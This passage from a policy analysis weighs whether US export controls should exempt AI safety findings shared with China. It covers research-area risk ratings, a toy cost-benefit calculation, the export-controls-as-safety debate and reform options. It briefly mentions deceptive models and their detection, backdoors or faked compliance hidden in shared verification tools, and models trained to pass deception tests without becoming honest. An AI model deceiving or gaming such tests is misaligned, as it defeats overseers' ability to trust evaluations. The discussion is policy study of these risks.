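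Supporters of an exemption can reply that refusals show only part of the law's effect, because a company won't apply if it expects a refusal, or begin a project if it fears a sudden order. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that when controls on Anthropic's models were abruptly imposed and removed in June 2026, this raised justified doubts about American companies as suppliers. A Chinese laboratory planning a year of joint tests would have the same doubts. Still, open exchange continues under present law. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at which researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University compared their countries' rules for advanced AI.

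The premise that the law blocks sharing therefore holds for a small group of findings. The law is plainly the obstacle when a laboratory wants to warn a listed developer privately about something too dangerous to publish, or when the finding concerns a particular weapon. It usually isn't the obstacle when a company has decided to keep a general alignment method secret.

### Whether sharing reduces danger more than it helps the rival

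Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison of what rivals could safely work on together. They rate four research areas against four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, improve the rival's abilities relative to one's own, or expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. It might also give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

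| Research area | Advances dangerous abilities everywhere | Gives the rival a relative gain | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
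| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a company's plan for what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They work well because they record what all the parties already know. The main risk is that a state shapes a standard to favor its own industry.

Verification methods check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. Checking a claim need not improve the model, and the parties can agree beforehand on what the check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states may photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security, and a partner who helped build the method could leave a hidden way to fake compliance.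 Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Evaluations carry more risk because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step," for instance, greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival that learns such techniques through joint testing can use them to improve its models as well as its tests. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, can serve almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

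These ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' own judgments, and they cover only the risks, not how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety. Their four areas also leave out new training methods, which are the core of alignment research. The area they rated safest is the one that least needs an exemption, because a protocol that codifies common knowledge is rarely controlled. An exemption could matter more for verification, since a method built into advanced chips could require technology controlled under entry 3E001.

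Sharing training methods is harder to defend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce higher-rated ones. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made them far more useful, so Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety method that improves performance. RAND notes that it works equally well for instilling liberal values or Communist Party ideology. RAND adds that a few interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs were no safer, and they are most useful to developers short of chips, as many Chinese companies are.

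RAND's other objection is that safety improvements can encourage people to take more risks. American officials worried that if Pakistan had better locks on its nuclear weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger. Similarly, a military that trusts its AI more may use it in more places, including some where it is still not reliable enough.

A toy calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that the rival's military AI has a 5 percent chance of starting an accidental war over the next decade, and that a shared finding would cut this to 4 percent. The finding would also raise the rival's chance of prevailing in a deliberate conflict over the same decade from 2 percent to 2.2 percent. The sender puts its loss from the accidental war at 100 and its loss if the rival prevails at 300. It should share the finding if

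fall in accident probability × loss from the accident > rise in the rival's chance of prevailing × loss if the rival prevails.

The left side is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the right side is 0.002 × 300 = 0.6, so the calculation favors sharing by 0.4. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which describes a different kind of finding.

| Assumption | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result for the sender |
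|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| The rival's chance of prevailing rises by 0.4 points instead of 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| The rival trusts the safer system and deploys 25 percent more of them | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The rival would have found the method itself after five years | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| A safeguard that does little except prevent accidents: risk falls by 0.3 points, the rival's chance rises by 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.06 | +0.24 |

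With these losses, sharing is worthwhile only if it lowers the accident probability by more than three times as much as it raises the rival's chance of prevailing. Because the finding cuts the accident probability from 5 to 4 percent, sharing stops being worthwhile once the rival's chance rises by more than a third of a percentage point, a change far too small for any intelligence agency to measure. Wider deployment can also cancel the benefit. The finding makes each system a fifth less dangerous, but if the rival deploys 25 percent more systems, the risk returns to 5 percent (4 × 1.25), and the extra systems would probably strengthen the rival further.

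People often argue that Chinese researchers will discover the same methods anyway. In the toy model, this halves both the gain and the loss from sharing, so it cannot by itself change whether the sender should share. RAND accepts that the argument has some truth but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. If the whole loss came in the early years, it would stay at 0.6 while the gain dropped to 0.5, and the sender would do better to withhold the finding.

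A state can therefore be confident about sharing only when the military benefit to the rival is close to zero. The last row yields less than the starting case, but its result would hold even if the estimate of the rival's gain were wrong by a factor of four. By this reasoning, the premise is sound for agreed procedures, many verification methods and warnings about particular accidents, but doubtful for general training methods.

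### Whether a rule can tell the findings apart

One option is to control specialised technology but not general technology. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop, which can make many specialised tools. Flynn argued that controls on general-purpose software would damage American research without stopping the software from spreading, because companies want to give it away. Controls on software made for a military purpose could work, but existing rules already covered most of it. Flynn assumed that each trained system does one narrow job, which is no longer true of language models, though the EAR and the ITAR still broadly distinguish between general and specialised technology.

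However, a line between general and specific technology does not separate safe technology from dangerous technology. It leaves a general method that makes every model more obedient and more useful uncontrolled, but restricts a device that stops an anti-aircraft gun from firing at its own crew, even though the device does little except prevent an accident.

Officials could judge a finding by its intended use, but a sender can describe almost any improvement as alignment, and the recipient can put it to another use. The exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and writing standards avoid much of this difficulty because both activities come with evidence of their purpose. A vulnerability report concerns a real flaw that someone has to fix, and standards work ends in a public document.

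An exemption for safety findings could require similar evidence. It might cover incident reports, tests that both sides have agreed to publish, or verification methods that an intergovernmental agreement calls for. It could exclude model weights, training code and techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Under such a rule, the laboratory in test case 2 could explain to Zhipu how to detect a deceptive model but could not send the method for training the deception away.

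Even the test might be misused. RAND notes that developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. A careless developer could likewise train a model to pass a deception test without making it honest. Still, officials could apply a rule of this kind without judging the sender's intent, though it would leave out most of what alignment researchers would call their best work.

### Export controls as a safety measure

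Some people who care about AI safety think that strict controls already serve it. The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that catastrophic risk grows as powerful AI spreads, so rules that limit the spread reduce the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related case in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He wants to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies, partly because he fears that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority, and partly to hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach.

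The essay was a reply to Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who had argued that Americans should not call export controls "AI safety". By the essay's account, Qian described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. She thought that linking the two hinders the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. A country that sees "safety" as a name for holding it back has less reason to listen when the same people recommend a safety test. *Bridge or Border*, a related article by Qian, contends that forcing scientists to choose between the two countries will reduce the world's ability to withstand shared threats.

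Chinese reactions to Amodei lend her some support. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, with China's cooperation, and for measures that would widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who called the argument contradictory, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who thought Amodei was protecting his company's competitive advantage. Global Times is state-run and had reason to print hostile views. But Xiao had written in May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, that safety was one of the few areas left for meaningful cooperation, so she is hardly opposed to it.

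*Export Controls Are AI Safety* accepts much of Qian's description, conceding that controls create winners and losers, that Americans too readily assume their own country should be in control, and that Americans should not expect help from Chinese researchers. It answers that the US government can impose controls while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers. It prefers controls combined with talks to controls alone, and controls alone to talks that depend on lifting them. It also doubts that limiting China's leading models is necessary while those models remain well short of dangerous.

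Other critics doubt that controls work at all. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, and Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, thinks that tighter controls strengthen the incentives that drive Chinese developers. If they are right, controls improve safety less than Amodei supposes but still damage trust.

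This dispute is almost entirely about chips and whole models, not safety findings. The essay compares export controls to a policy that stops countries from getting nuclear weapons while helping them with reactor safety and waste disposal. Anyone who accepts this comparison has a reason to favour an exemption for safety findings, which correspond to the help with reactors. But the exemption would conflict with the controls when a finding also makes AI cheaper to train. A more efficient model design, for example, would let a Chinese company do more with the chips it has, which would weaken the controls the essay defends.

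### Guidance, an exception, declassification or a review body

None of the better-known proposals of 2026 seems to ask for an export exemption specifically for alignment research. The 2025 safe harbour for biological-weapons tests would mainly help scientists from friendly countries. Liu Chong's shared terms need no exemption, and Bessent's "best practices" for testing probably need none if they stay general. RAND had earlier advised avoiding technical cooperation in favour of subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States could learn something there, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of reporting. So far, governments have chosen subjects that the law already allows them to discuss.

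Four reforms would go further, and they would help with different test cases.

| Reform | What it would change | Who could adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from BIS and the State Department | Confirms that general methods and test scores normally need no licence | The agencies, without new legislation | Gives listed organisations nothing |
| A licence exception that also covers the Entity List | Lets laboratories send defined safety findings to Zhipu or the Beijing Academy | BIS | Does not reach weapons or classified results |
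| Routine declassification of general lessons | Frees lessons such as the one about two sensors in test case 6 | Agencies, or the President by order | Informs every country at once |
| A review body for individual findings | Weighs the risk of accidents against military loss, case by case | The President, and Congress for some weapons findings | Slow, and inclined to refuse |

Guidance would be the cheapest option. A two-page notice that general alignment methods are ordinarily EAR99, with examples, would help small laboratories that cannot afford an export lawyer. It would also test whether uncertainty holds researchers back. If sharing does not increase after the notice, the main obstacle is probably something else.

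A licence exception would do more for test case 2, but BIS would have to write it so that it overrides the Entity List, as the standards exemption does, and specify whether it covers access to a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas an online model is continuously available. An exception would not give complete certainty either. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that BIS restricted Claude Fable 5 through a private "is-informed" letter, and it could use another such letter to halt an exchange that the exception allowed.

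Routine declassification suits military work better. Testers could write the general lesson of each failure in a separate unclassified paragraph, and a reviewer could clear it for release within a fixed time. The lesson would reach China without contact between the two armed forces, and American contractors would also learn from it. The agency would have to watch for lessons that identify a particular weapon, and some lessons would be too general to help anyone.

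A review body could decide the cases that no general rule handles, such as a warning about a specific kind of false alarm. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments already decide together who goes on the Entity List, so joint review has a precedent. Unlike them, this body would have to judge what a lower risk of accidental war is worth, which the foreign-disclosure tests give officials no way to estimate. With technical staff, it could at least make that estimate openly, using the comparison in the toy calculation.

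A review body would probably still refuse most requests. An official who approves a disclosure that helps the Chinese navy may have to explain it to Congress, but is unlikely to be blamed for withholding a warning that might have prevented an accident. A deadline and a duty to give written reasons would reduce this bias toward refusal a little. The body also could not approve help with a weapon unless the President partly lifted the statutory arms ban or Congress changed it, so its first useful cases would more likely be civilian findings that are too dangerous to publish.
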